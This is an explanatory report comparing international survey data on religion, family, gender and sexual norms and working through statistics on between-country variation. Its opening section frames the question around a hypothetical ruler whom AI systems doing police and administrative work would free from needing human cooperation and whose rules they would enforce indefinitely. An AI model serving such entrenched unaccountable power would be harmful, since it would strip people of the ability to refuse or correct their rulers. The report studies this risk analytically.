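# Religion, family and sexual norms as the values on which societies differ most

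## What the surveys measure and what the question is

Religion, family and sexual conduct are among the subjects on which countries differ most in international opinion surveys. In some countries, most people say that God is central to their lives, that children should learn obedience, and that homosexuality, abortion and divorce are never justifiable. In others, most people hold nearly the opposite views. By contrast, national averages are fairly close on whether theft or bribery can be justified.

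These differences bear on a question about the long-term future. If one person or small group (a "controller") could set the norms for everyone over a long period, on which matters would the rest of humanity most object, and how much? Advanced AI is the reason to take this possibility seriously. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, and every ruler eventually dies. AI systems that did the work of police and administrators would make rulers less dependent on human cooperation, and systems that kept enforcing a fixed set of rules might let those rules outlast the ruler. Nobody holds such power today, and people disagree about whether anyone could get it.

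The big values surveys measure how far apart people's own norms are. This is a reasonable place to start, but it is only a proxy for how strongly people would object to living under someone else's norms, which the surveys do not cover.

### The surveys

The main source is the World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981 and by its own count has covered almost 120 societies with nearly 95% of the world's population. It grew out of a European survey of the same year. That survey aimed for 1,000 interviews per country, according to the European Values Study's *Methods and sample*.

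The basic design has changed little. Every few years, in a round of fieldwork called a wave, national teams draw a new sample of adults living in private households. According to its documentation, the World Values Survey required at least 1,000 people per country up to 2012. Since 2017 it has required an "effective" sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people. An effective sample of 1,200 is one that is as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people. The teams translate an English master questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population, and in most countries interviewers ask the questions face to face.

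Because each wave draws new people, the data can show that a country has changed but not that any particular person has. Small countries get samples about as large as those of big countries, so an average across countries is not an average across the world's population. Andorra, for example, has roughly 80,000 inhabitants and contributed about a thousand interviews to the latest completed wave.

That wave, the seventh, ran from 2017 to 2022, with a late addition from India in 2023. Researchers often pool it with its sister survey, the European Values Study. The combined file has 102 surveys and more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to the study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave started in January 2024. A World Values Survey call for researchers (2025) shows fieldwork running into 2026 and teams in several countries seeking funding, so most comparisons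 across many countries still use the seventh.

Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation in Washington, covers fewer countries at a time but surveys them more often. Its question on morality has a different form. Respondents say whether a behaviour is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Pew asked this question again in several regions in 2025.

### The questions

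Four kinds of question from the master questionnaire of the World Values Survey matter most here:

- **God.** "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important).
- **Obedience.** The interviewer shows a card with eleven qualities that children can learn at home, and the respondent picks up to five. Obedience and religious faith are on the card, and so are independence, imagination and tolerance.
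- **Jobs.** Respondents agree or disagree, in five steps, that "when jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women".
- **Justifiability.** Respondents place a list of actions on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Homosexuality, abortion and divorce are on the list, next to cheating on taxes, taking bribes and a man beating his wife.

The form of a question affects what the answer means. A mother who thinks obedience is important, but ranks it sixth among the qualities on the card, is counted as not having chosen it. The ten-point "justifiable" scale does not separate moral disapproval from a wish for prohibition. Someone who answers 1 on abortion may want it banned, or may only think it wrong and wish people would not do it.

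The results also depend on where an analyst cuts the scale. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) counts every answer from 1 to 4. In the World Values Survey (2024) file for Taiwan, from 2019, 29% of respondents chose 1, while 46% chose an answer from 1 to 4.

### Maps and indices

Analysts usually combine questions. The best-known combination is the Inglehart-Welzel map, named after Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, and Christian Welzel, its vice-president. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much weight religious doctrine carries in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how freely individuals plan their lives apart from obligations to kin. Countries' positions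 relative to each other have stayed very stable, even as the gaps on several questions have widened since 1981.

The map is a crude way to compare norms on religion, family and sex. *Inglehart's values*, a short list of the map's ten ingredients, puts the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and an index of children's qualities on the first axis. Homosexuality is on the second, with happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions and a question about national priorities. So abortion and homosexuality are on different axes, and a country can move towards self-expression because its people have become happier. The map's makers also favour one direction of change, describing humanity in their 2023 announcement as being in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". Plenty of religious conservatives would call the same movement decline, and the survey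 data cannot settle which view is right.

Welzel later built two separate indices, each from twelve questions in four groups of three, and each running from 0 to 1. He calls one of them emancipative values. Its four groups are:

- autonomy (choosing independence and imagination for children, and not obedience);
- equality (rejecting men's priority in jobs, university education and political leadership);
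- choice (accepting homosexuality, abortion and divorce);
- voice (giving priority to free speech and to people's say in government and at work).

A respondent who answers 10 on divorce and 1 on both homosexuality and abortion gets scores of 1, 0 and 0, which average to 0.33 for choice. The index is the average of the four group scores. In *Mapping Differences*, a chapter of his book *Freedom Rising*, Welzel (2014) defends this as a "formative" index, meaning that he combines the questions because his theory defines them as parts of one thing, whether or not people who give one of the answers also give the others. He also argues that the index is not specific to the West, but other researchers dispute this.

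His other index, the sacred-secular dimension, runs from deference to religion, nation and authority at one end to distance from them at the other. Only three of its twelve questions concern religion (how much it matters, attendance at services, and whether one is a religious person). The rest cover pride in one's nation, respect for authority, making one's parents proud, dodging fares and taxes, bribery, and confidence in the army, the police and the courts. A regular churchgoer who distrusts the courts and finds fare-dodging acceptable would score somewhat closer to the secular end. This dimension therefore differs from religiosity, which is how much religion matters in a person's belief, practice and daily life. Religiosity is also separate from which religion a person names.

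In *Emancipating Sexuality*, Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015) examined the choice group separately. Country averages ranged from 0.03 in Bangladesh to 0.80 in Sweden, on a scale that ends at 1. They also described support for sexual freedoms as the least agreed-upon of the four groups, because its variance coefficient was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for voice, 0.70 for autonomy and 0.50 for gender equality.

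That second finding is weaker than it looks. The coefficient appears to be the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) divided by the average, and average support for sexual freedoms is low, at 0.31 against 0.56 for gender equality. Multiplying each coefficient by its average gives nearly equal standard deviations of about 0.28 for sexual freedoms, 0.27 for voice, 0.31 for autonomy and 0.28 for gender equality, so most of the ranking comes from dividing by different averages. The coefficient also doesn't separate disagreement between countries from disagreement within them, which is the distinction that matters most here.

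### The between-country share

A better measure for that purpose is the between-country share: the part of all variation in answers that lies between countries and not among people in the same country. For a yes/no question the formula is

between-country share = variance of the country percentages ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the overall proportion who say yes, and the percentages enter as fractions. The denominator is the total variation. Count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and the variance of all the answers is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when opinion splits evenly. This total divides exactly into two parts, the variance of the country figures around *p* and the average variance inside the countries. The share is the first part over the total.

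If 90% of people say yes in one country and 10% in another of equal size, the overall proportion *p* is 0.5. Each country lies 0.4 from *p*, so the variance between countries is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25, so the share of the variation that lies between the countries is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. If the figures are 60% and 40% instead, each country lies 0.1 from *p*, and the share is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04.

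The second result is smaller than many people expect from a 20-point gap. Two people picked at random, one from each of those countries, will agree 48% of the time, while two from the same country will agree 52% of the time, so knowing someone's nationality barely helps predict their answer. In the 90/10 case, the figures are 18% and 82%.

In Jordan (World Values Survey, 2023) and Andorra (World Values Survey, 2023), answers about homosexuality lie near opposite ends of the scale. Answers in Singapore (World Values Survey, 2024) and Taiwan fall in between.

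| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 ("never") | 2 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2018 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Singapore, 2019–20 | 46% | 33% | 19% |
| Taiwan, 2019 | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Andorra, 2018 | 6% | 13% | 80% |

If "never" counts as a yes and the countries are treated as equal in size, the between-country share is about 0.70 for Jordan and Andorra and about 0.03 for Taiwan and Singapore, which are 17 points apart. These figures come from raw counts of interviews, and the IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys, warns against reading such counts as estimates for a population. The counts are good enough to illustrate the formula and to show how much the result depends on which countries are included. A worldwide figure also depends on whether China counts once or in proportion to its population.

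A country's average can hide wide disagreement among its people. The Taiwanese average on this question is about 4.4, yet fewer than 4% of Taiwanese respondents chose 4. Nearly three in ten chose the bottom of the scale, and almost as many placed themselves in the upper half. Answers about religion can be similarly divided. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Czechia, one of the least religious countries in Europe, 30% said that God was not at all important in their lives, while about a third gave a score of 6 or more. A controller who imposed the average Czech or Taiwanese view on the world would also be imposing it on many Czechs or Taiwanese who don't share it.

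The between-country share indicates where objectors live but not how many there are. If every country split evenly over abortion, the share would be zero, and half of humanity would still disagree with whatever view the controller took. A high share means that objections would follow borders, with whole societies finding the rules alien. The number of objectors depends on the overall proportion of people who hold each view, and how much they would mind depends on how strongly they feel, which a yes-or-no answer does not record.

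### "Secular" and "religious" controllers

The labels "secular" and "religious" each cover a wide range of programmes that a controller might pursue, so they describe more than two possible futures. A controller's beliefs are also distinct from what the controller would make other people do.

Some items in the questionnaire help to keep these apart. Besides asking about God and prayer, interviewers ask whether the respondent's own religion is the only acceptable one, whether religion is basically about following norms and ceremonies or about doing good to other people, and whether it would be good to have a system of religious law without parties or elections. A person can pray several times a day and still reject that system. Such a tolerant believer may think abortion gravely wrong but leave the decision to each woman. A militant atheist, at the other extreme, would close the churches and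 forbid parents to teach their faith. Some unbelievers disapprove of homosexuality and think men should have first claim on jobs, and some devout people hold neither view.

So we can predict very little about how a controller would rule from just the label. A devout Muslim might well prefer an atheist who left the mosques alone to a Muslim ruler from a stricter school than her own.

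## Opinion surveys: which issues divide publics most

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviours was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue: homosexuality, abortion, divorce, contraception, extramarital affairs, pornography, gambling, drinking alcohol and using marijuana. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which make it possible to rank the behaviours by how much national publics disagree about them.

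### Nine behaviours in 25 countries

The survey used national samples. Interviewers reached 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, an average of nearly 1,200 per country. In the United States, Pew asked 3,605 members of its standing panel most of the questions in March. In May, it asked a separate group of 8,937 the question about homosexuality.

The table gives the lowest and highest share of people in any country who called each behaviour morally unacceptable. The last two columns are calculated from Pew's percentages, but Pew did not publish them. They give every country equal weight, whatever its population. The standard deviation measures the spread of the country percentages, not of individual answers.

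| Behaviour | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation (points) | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 5% (Germany, Sweden) | 96% (Nigeria) | 27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion | 5% (Sweden) | 93% (Indonesia) | 25 | 0.26 |
| Drinking alcohol | 7% (Australia, Sweden) | 83% (Indonesia) | 21 | 0.20 |
| Using marijuana | 19% (Canada) | 91% (Indonesia) | 21 | 0.17 |
| Gambling | 27% (Canada) | 89% (Indonesia) | 19 | 0.14 |
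| Pornography (24 countries) | 20% (Japan) | 85% (Indonesia, Nigeria) | 17 | 0.12 |
| Divorce | 4% (Sweden) | 65% (India) | 16 | 0.16 |
| Contraception | 1% (Sweden) | 48% (India) | 13 | 0.15 |
| Extramarital affairs | 53% (France) | 92% (Indonesia, Turkey) | 10 | 0.06 |

Homosexuality and abortion rank highest on both measures, and extramarital affairs rank last. The order in between depends on the measure. Pornography has a slightly larger standard deviation than divorce but a smaller between-country share, because opinion on pornography splits almost evenly overall, while only 19% of people in the average country disapprove of divorce. When disapproval is rare, total variation is smaller, so a gap of the same size between countries makes up more of it.

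Even on homosexuality, two-thirds of the variation in opinion lies within countries. Two people picked at random from the same country agree about 69% of the time, meaning that both call homosexuality unacceptable or neither does, compared with about 54% for two people from different countries. For extramarital affairs the figures are 64% and 62%, so coming from the same country makes almost no difference.

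The world's publics disagree about some sexual norms but not others. In all 25 countries in Pew's sample, more than half of adults think extramarital affairs are wrong, and Americans (90%) are about as strict as Indonesians and Turks (92%). Publics also broadly agree on contraception, which fewer than half of adults in each country call unacceptable.

No such position exists on homosexuality. Majorities call it unacceptable in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey, and in the other 19 countries they do not. On abortion the split is nine countries to 16. Any official moral teaching on either subject would contradict what most people think in at least six countries. (Laws are a separate matter.)

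Abortion and homosexuality, the two most divisive issues, also divide countries along different lines. In Brazil, 73% disapprove of abortion but only 28% disapprove of homosexuality, and Mexico and Argentina have the same pattern. In Turkey the pattern is reversed, as 51% disapprove of abortion and 80% of homosexuality, and South Korea also leans that way. Swedes are among the most permissive people in the survey on sex, yet 59% of them disapprove of marijuana use, compared with 23% of Americans. Only 12% of Italians disapprove of homosexuality, but 71% disapprove of gambling. Knowing only whether a country is "liberal" or "conservative" would lead to wrong predictions about many of these views.

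The size of the between-country shares depends a good deal on which countries Pew chose, but the top and bottom of the ranking are fairly stable. Indonesia and Nigeria are extreme on most of the nine behaviours. Leaving both out lowers the between-country share for homosexuality from 0.33 to 0.23 and for abortion from 0.26 to 0.20, but these two issues still rank first and second, and affairs still rank last. The 0.33 figure therefore can't be taken as an estimate for humanity as a whole.

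The gaps in Pew's list also call for caution. It leaves out Russia, Pakistan, every Arab country and China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. Indonesia and Turkey are the only countries on the list with a large Muslim majority. Adding Arab and South Asian countries might well widen the spread on homosexuality, but it is hard to guess how China would affect the ranking.

Pew also worded the question slightly differently in the United States, asking whether each behaviour was "morally wrong" rather than "morally unacceptable". This hardly affects the ranking, because dropping the United States moves the share for homosexuality from 0.33 to 0.34.

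Pew's interview method is a bigger worry. Evans and colleagues report that Pew interviewed people face to face in 10 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya, India and Turkey, and by telephone in 13, most of them in Europe. On average, 58% disapproved of homosexuality in the face-to-face countries and 19% in the telephone countries. The interview method is unlikely to have produced a gap that large, but some people may be less willing to voice an unpopular opinion to a stranger in their home, and these data can't show how many.

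The percentages also measure only disapproval. In Australia, 25% of adults say gambling is morally acceptable and 43% say it is not a moral issue. The table counts both groups as not disapproving, though the second group might resent any official moral line on gambling, even a favourable one. Pew's published figures also omit people who volunteered that it "depends on the situation", a natural answer to a question about abortion.

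Most important, all nine behaviours Pew chose are matters of private conduct on which religions have traditionally had rules. The list leaves out theft, cruelty, taxation and the treatment of foreigners. The survey can therefore show that homosexuality divides countries more than gambling does, but not that sex divides them more than property or politics. Showing that would require surveys with a much wider range of questions.

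### Religion

A question about God and morality in Pew's 2025 survey divided countries about as much as homosexuality did. The share who think that a person must believe in God to be moral and have good values ranges from 10% in Sweden to 99% in Indonesia (Evans, 2026, *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary*). Calculated as before, the standard deviation is 28 points and the between-country share is 0.32.

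Countries differ less over whether God exists than over whether belief in God is necessary for morality. Evans compares the answers on morality with figures on belief in God, nearly all from 2024, which range from 33% in Sweden to 100% in Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. For belief in God, the standard deviation is 21 points and the share is 0.22. Much of the difference comes from countries where most people believe in God but far fewer think belief is necessary for morality. The figures are 83% and 16% in Poland, and 90% and 44% in Argentina.

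The question about morality matters more for life under a controller, because it concerns other people. A Pole who believes in God can usually accept that an atheist might govern decently. But in Indonesia, Kenya and India, at least 85% of adults think that morality requires belief in God, which gives them a reason to distrust a secular ruler before the ruler has done anything.

How much religion matters to people also varies widely between countries. In Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025), which covers 36 countries, 97% of Bangladeshis say religion is very important in their lives, compared with 7% of Japanese. The figure is around three-quarters or more in about a dozen countries and a quarter or less in roughly another dozen. The United States (38%), Israel (37%) and Argentina (37%) are near the middle.

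Pew has also combined about 15 years of its surveys to compare 102 countries and territories. This list includes more of Africa and Europe, so its highest and lowest places are different. Christian Today's *Religion, prayer most important in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America* names Senegal, Mali, Tanzania, Guinea-Bissau, Rwanda and Zambia as places where at least 90% call religion very important. In Estonia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Latvia and Finland, 10% or fewer do. The median across all 102 places is 55%, according to *Religion's Importance Varies Around the World* from Pew Charitable Trusts, Pew Research Center's parent organisation. Some of these figures are many years old, so they are a better guide to the range than to any one country's position today.

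Gallup gets higher numbers by asking a looser question, whether religion is an important part of people's daily life. In its *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World*, 83% of people in the median country answered yes in 2024. The median among the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, was 36%. Both medians count every country once, whatever its size. People who have lived only in rich countries are therefore likely to underestimate how religious the rest of the world is.

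### Gender roles

The recent evidence on gender is more mixed, and how much countries differ depends largely on how general the question is. They give fairly similar answers to questions about equality in the abstract. For *International Women's Day 2026* (2026), the market research company Ipsos surveyed 23,268 adults in 29 countries. The share who said achieving equality between men and women was important to them personally ranged from 51% in South Korea to 79% in India. The standard deviation is only 7 points and the between-country share about 0.02, lower than for any of Pew's nine behaviours.

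The word "equality" can mean equal pay, an equal say at home, or equal respect for different roles, and respondents presumably interpreted it differently. Their answers are therefore weak grounds for concluding that Indians are more egalitarian than South Koreans.

Countries were further apart on whether equal rights for women had "gone far enough". Agreement ran from 28% in Japan to 81% in Thailand, with a standard deviation of 12 points and a share of 0.06. But this question asks people to compare their own country with what they would like it to be. Someone in Japan who disagrees and someone in Thailand who agrees may want the same rights for women, and differ only in whether their country already has them. The Thai answers are also puzzling, because Thais were the most likely to agree both that efforts for women had led to discrimination against men (80%) and that things would work better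 with more women in senior positions (76%). Some of this might be a habit of agreeing with whatever statement is on the screen.

Societies seem to differ more on specific questions about authority in marriage. In the same survey, 60% of Malaysians agreed that a wife should always obey her husband and 17% disagreed (Malay Mail, 2026). Ipsos' *Almost a third of Gen Z men globally agree a wife should obey her husband* (2026) reports that 31% of the youngest men across the 29 countries agreed, compared with 18% of the youngest women and 6% of baby-boom women. Malaysians overall were about twice as likely to agree as the youngest men across all the countries.

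In an earlier survey, Pew asked whether marriage is more satisfying when both partners have jobs and look after the home, or when the husband earns and the wife takes care of the house and children. Pew interviewed 38,426 people in 34 countries in 2019, and majorities nearly everywhere chose the shared arrangement (Pew Research Center, 2020). About four in ten preferred the traditional one in India, Indonesia, Lebanon, Turkey and Tunisia. By contrast, Pew found near-unanimous opposition to homosexuality in Indonesia and Nigeria.

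Ipsos's figures probably understate how much opinion varies worldwide. Ipsos interviewed people online almost everywhere, and it warns that its samples in Malaysia, Indonesia, Türkiye and ten other countries are more urban, better educated or better off than the population. The survey included only one African country, South Africa, and no Arab countries. Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris, a political scientist at Harvard, found the least support for gender equality in Morocco, Egypt, Bangladesh and Jordan, and the most in Finland, Sweden, West Germany, Canada and Norway. Their World Values Survey data are now more than 20 years old, but the rankings suggest that Ipsos left out some of the countries where opinion is most traditional.

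New surveys will allow better comparisons. Results from the World Values Survey's eighth wave are coming out one country at a time, and diaNEOsis, a Greek research institute, has already released those for Greece. Interviewing for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in the first country in December 2025.

### "The West" and "Islam"

The idea that cultures differ most over sex and gender became well known through a debate about the causes of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the 1990s the political scientist Samuel Huntington had predicted a "clash of civilizations", in which the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between large cultural blocs with different religious traditions. After the attacks, many commentators thought he had been right about the West and Islam, and that the two disagreed most about democracy.

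Inglehart and Norris tested this with World Values Survey data. Norris and Inglehart (2002), in *Islam & the West*, compared 75 societies and concluded that Huntington was right that religious traditions leave a lasting mark on values, but wrong about which values. In their phrase, the gap had more to do with "Eros" than with "Demos", that is, with sex more than with government by the people. They made the case to a wider public in *Foreign Policy* magazine in 2003, and University of Michigan's *Attitudes toward sex, not democracy, divide the West and Islam* (2003) gives the main figures:

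| | Western countries | Muslim countries |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy is better than any other form of government | 86% | 87% |
| Supports gender equality | 82% | 55% |
| Tolerates divorce | 60% | 35% |
| Expresses some tolerance of homosexuality | 53% | 12% |
| Tolerates abortion | 48% | 25% |

The near-identical figures on democracy could hide a great deal of disagreement, because almost everyone approves of democracy when asked, including people who mean quite different things by it. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because 61% of each group also strongly disagreed that it is best to have a powerful leader who ignores elections, a question that leaves less room for lip service. But agreement about elections is only one part of politics, and Norris and Inglehart found that Western and Muslim publics differed over the role religious leaders should play in society.

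The objections to using "the West" and "Islam" as units are more serious, and Norris and Inglehart (2002) partly anticipated them. In *Islamic Culture and Democracy*, they note that many non-Islamic societies agree with Islamic ones about religious leadership. Calling the difference a conflict between the West and Islam therefore makes it sound as if Muslims hold the unusual view, when it is the West that does.

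People also disagree widely within each bloc, which the averages don't show. If we treat the two blocs as equal in size, the difference between them accounts for about 19% of the variation in answers on homosexuality, 8% on gender equality, and 6% each on divorce and abortion (again, our calculation from the published percentages). The other 94% or so of the variation on abortion is within the blocs. A quarter of people in the Muslim countries expressed tolerance of abortion, and about half of those in the West did not.

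A table of this kind also cannot show that Islam causes these differences. The University of Michigan's announcement quotes Inglehart and Norris calling an Islamic heritage one of the most powerful barriers to gender equality. But the Muslim countries surveyed were also generally poorer than the Western ones and had less schooling. Researchers have to separate these influences before they can say what religion contributes.

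The blocs look even weaker in Pew's 2025 results. Disapproval of homosexuality is 80% in both mostly Christian Kenya and mostly Muslim Turkey, and a majority also disapproves in South Korea, which is neither mostly Christian nor mostly Muslim. Members of one religion can differ widely. In Indonesia, 93% of Muslims call abortion wrong, compared with about a third of Muslims in Israel. Across whole countries, 47% of people call it wrong in the United States and 5% in Sweden, a gap of 42 points. Indonesia (93%) and Turkey (51%) are just as far apart, while the United States and Turkey differ by only four points.

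## Comparative studies: how these values rank and why they cluster

A fair ranking of the subjects on which countries differ needs the same people to answer questions on many subjects. Pew's list of private behaviours can't show whether countries disagree more about sex than about money, honesty or politics. Comparing separate surveys can't show this either, because each covers different countries. If one survey gives a share of 0.30 for religion and another gives 0.25 for attitudes to money, the order might reverse if both sets of questions were asked in the same countries.

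### One survey on many subjects

In 2012 the psychologist Gerard Saucier and a large international team ran a survey of this kind. Its 281 questions came from 17 sources and covered nearly 50 psychological measures, from personality and moral principles to materialism and nationalism. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in a Global "Survey of World Views"*, report that 8,883 people in 33 countries took part online, in 21 languages. Almost all were students. Lecturers recruited them with flyers that carried a login code, and most participants received about $20. The team gave priority to countries with large populations or economies, but found no partners in Iran, Pakistan or Nigeria. The 33 countries hold about two-thirds of the world's people.

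For each question, the team calculated the between-country share, leaving out three countries with small samples. These are the averages for some of the main groups of questions:

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Between-country share | Share adjusted for answering style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious practice and devotion | 5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Ethnonationalism | 4 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Customs | 6 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
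| Family values | 8 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Moral principles (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity) | 22 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Individualism and collectivism | 16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Schwartz's basic values (such as power, security, achievement) | 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Personality | 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All questions | 281 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

For the last column, the team rescaled each person's answers so that everyone's had the same average and spread. This removes the effect of any habit of agreeing with everything or choosing extreme answers, but it also removes some real differences of opinion.

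Religion comes first by a wide margin. The two highest shares, both 0.39, were for how often students pray or study scripture in private and how often they attend services. These questions may rank highest partly because they asked for a frequency, such as once a week, which means much the same everywhere. But the share was almost as high (0.36) for trying to carry one's religion into all other dealings in life, which students rated on a scale of how true it was for them. It was 0.33 for the statement that religion should play the most important role in civil affairs.

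Cross-cultural psychologists have mostly studied other things, such as individualism and Schwartz's values, and the countries differed much less on those.

On the family, the students disagreed most about authority. The statements that the father should be the head of the family and that the mother should accept his decisions each had a share of 0.22. Four questions about authority averaged 0.20, or 0.14 after the adjustment. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences between men and women, because the proportion of women ranged from 22% in the Bangladeshi sample to 88% in the Polish one, and the published shares are not adjusted for this.

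The results on customs are weaker evidence about values, because these questions began "In this society" and students described what other people do, for example whether a mother sleeps with her child until well past its second birthday (0.30). A Kenyan and a German could give different answers even if they agreed completely about how children ought to sleep, or if neither objected to the other society's custom. The same is true of a question from another source about whether children live with their parents until they marry (0.31). The wording alone doesn't produce high shares, since six questions about how strictly "this country" enforces its norms averaged only 0.07.

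The results for nationalism complicate a ranking that puts religion, family and sex at the top. The ethnonationalism questions, one of which is about whether the homeland is sacred, had a higher average share than the family questions. Saucier and colleagues suggest that such feelings are quasi-religious, following the sociologist Anthony D. Smith, who called nationalism a "surrogate religion". This interpretation preserves the ranking, but partly by broadening the definition of religion.

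Under a single worldwide controller, nationalism could matter even more than its share suggests. Two peoples who both say their first loyalty is to their ancestors' heritage count as agreeing, yet each would object to rule by the other. Similarly, a devout Egyptian and a devout Filipino may both want religion to come first in civil affairs but have different religions in mind.

Sexual norms hardly feature in the survey. None of the 42 questions with the largest differences mentions homosexuality, abortion, divorce or sexual conduct. Those 42 include five of the six questions on customs, but not the one about sex. Pew's share of 0.33 for homosexuality would rank near the top in this survey, but the comparison is loose because Pew interviewed national samples in a different set of countries.

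Students are an unusual sample, but probably not a misleading one on religion. University students in poorer countries were much more religious than students in countries with more schooling, even though they tend to come from privileged families and might be expected to be unusually secular. Saucier and colleagues also cite Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011), who used representative samples from 62 nations and found a share of 0.30 for the importance of God and lower shares for other kinds of content.

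### Cultural distance

Another approach is to combine the answers on many subjects into one number for each pair of countries. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, borrowed a statistic for this from population genetics, the fixation index. Geneticists use it to measure how separate two populations are. At any one place in the genome people carry different variants of a gene, and the index compares how often two people from the combined population carry different variants with how often two people from the same population do. Muthukrishna and colleagues treated each survey question as a place in the genome and each answer as a variant:

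fixation index = (*H*ₜ − *H*ₛ) ÷ *H*ₜ

Here *H*ₜ is the chance that two people from the combined population give different answers, and *H*ₛ is the chance that two people from the same country do. For a yes/no question, this measure equals the between-country share, so two countries of equal size where 90% and 10% say yes again get 0.64. The cultural distance between two countries is the average over all questions. It is 0 if both countries have the same distribution of answers to every question, and 1 if everyone within each country agrees but the two countries differ on every question.

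The team used World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. It merged "strongly agree" with "agree" so that a national habit of answering emphatically would not count as a difference. The distance from the United States is 0.026 for Canada, 0.115 for Japan, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt, the farthest.

Muthukrishna and colleagues score Zambia (0.083) as culturally closer to the United States than Sweden (0.115) or Norway (0.124) is, even though at least 90% of Zambians call religion very important and only 38% of Americans do. Their scores are averages over every topic, with no breakdown, so they can hide a large gap on a single topic.

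*Religion and global cultural diversity*, a preprint by the economist Jeanet Bentzen and three co-authors, applied a version of the same index to the World Values Survey and its European sister survey, with up to 640,110 people in 117 countries. The researchers compared answers within four sets of questions: what matters in life (family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion), which qualities children should learn, which organisations people belong to, and which of these they are active in. Countries differed most over religion, whose importance varied between them five to ten times as much as that of family, politics or work.

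Differences in wealth or schooling don't seem to explain why societies differ most on religion. Bentzen and colleagues report in their *Supporting Information* that religion still ranks first when they compare people of the same income group, education, age or sex, and when they compare countries on the same continent. It also ranks first among people of the same denomination, so much of the variation is in how religious people are rather than which faith they belong to.

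Countries differ little over how important family is, but Saucier's students differed a good deal over who should be in charge of it. The preprint is also limited by its choice of questions. Bentzen and colleagues chose four sets that each included at least one question about religion, and none of them covers sexual conduct. In a fair comparison, countries differed more over religion than over friendship, hard work or politics, but the preprint didn't compare religion with homosexuality or abortion. Judging by Pew's figures, those two probably rank near the top as well.

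### What "differ most" means

Some psychologists think that research of this kind gives the wrong impression by looking only for differences. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) measured similarity instead. They took 22 variables from the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, including trust, basic values and moral attitudes, and used data from 86,272 people to compare men with women, and pairs of income groups, religious denominations and countries. On average, the distributions of answers in each pair overlapped by more than 90%.

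Yemenis, for example, trust science more than Americans do by about half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a medium-sized difference. Yet the two countries' answers overlap by 80%.

This is consistent with the other studies, because overlap and between-country share can describe the same gap. If two countries are equal in size and their answers form bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart, the between-country share is *d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4). The first three overlaps below are from Hanel and colleagues, and the other figures follow from the formulas.

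| Gap between the averages (standard deviations) | Overlap | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 48% | 0.33 |

People in different countries give much the same range of answers on most subjects. But on religion's role in civil affairs, with a share of 0.33, the overlap for two such countries is only about half, so an average over 22 variables is a poor guide to the most divisive ones. These overlap figures are rough because real answers are rarely bell-shaped.

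Hanel and colleagues also propose counting two groups as more different than similar if their answers overlap by less than 50% and their medians are more than half the length of the scale apart. India and Libya meet only the first condition on trust in science. Their answers overlap by 42%, but the typical Indian and the typical Libyan both trust science and differ only over how much. Jordan and Andorra meet both conditions on homosexuality. In the World Values Survey counts given earlier, their answers overlap by at most 16%, and their medians are at least five steps apart on a scale nine steps long. They are an extreme pair, but they show that some societies are on opposite sides of this question.

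"Differ most" describes a ranking. A person's country predicts their answers on religion better than on any other subject in these surveys, but it still leaves at least 60% of the variation in those answers unexplained.

Values also vary within countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average cultural distance between regions of 0.11 in India, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Regions of India differ on average about as much as the United States and Japan do. An American who judges by the variety at home will underestimate how much a single set of national norms would bother people elsewhere.

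### Why the attitudes go together

How many people would object to a controller's rules depends on whether the same people object to all of them. Suppose there are six rules and 20% of people object to each. If the objections are unrelated, about 74% of people will object to at least one rule. If the same people object to all six, only 20% will object at all, but they will find the whole order alien.

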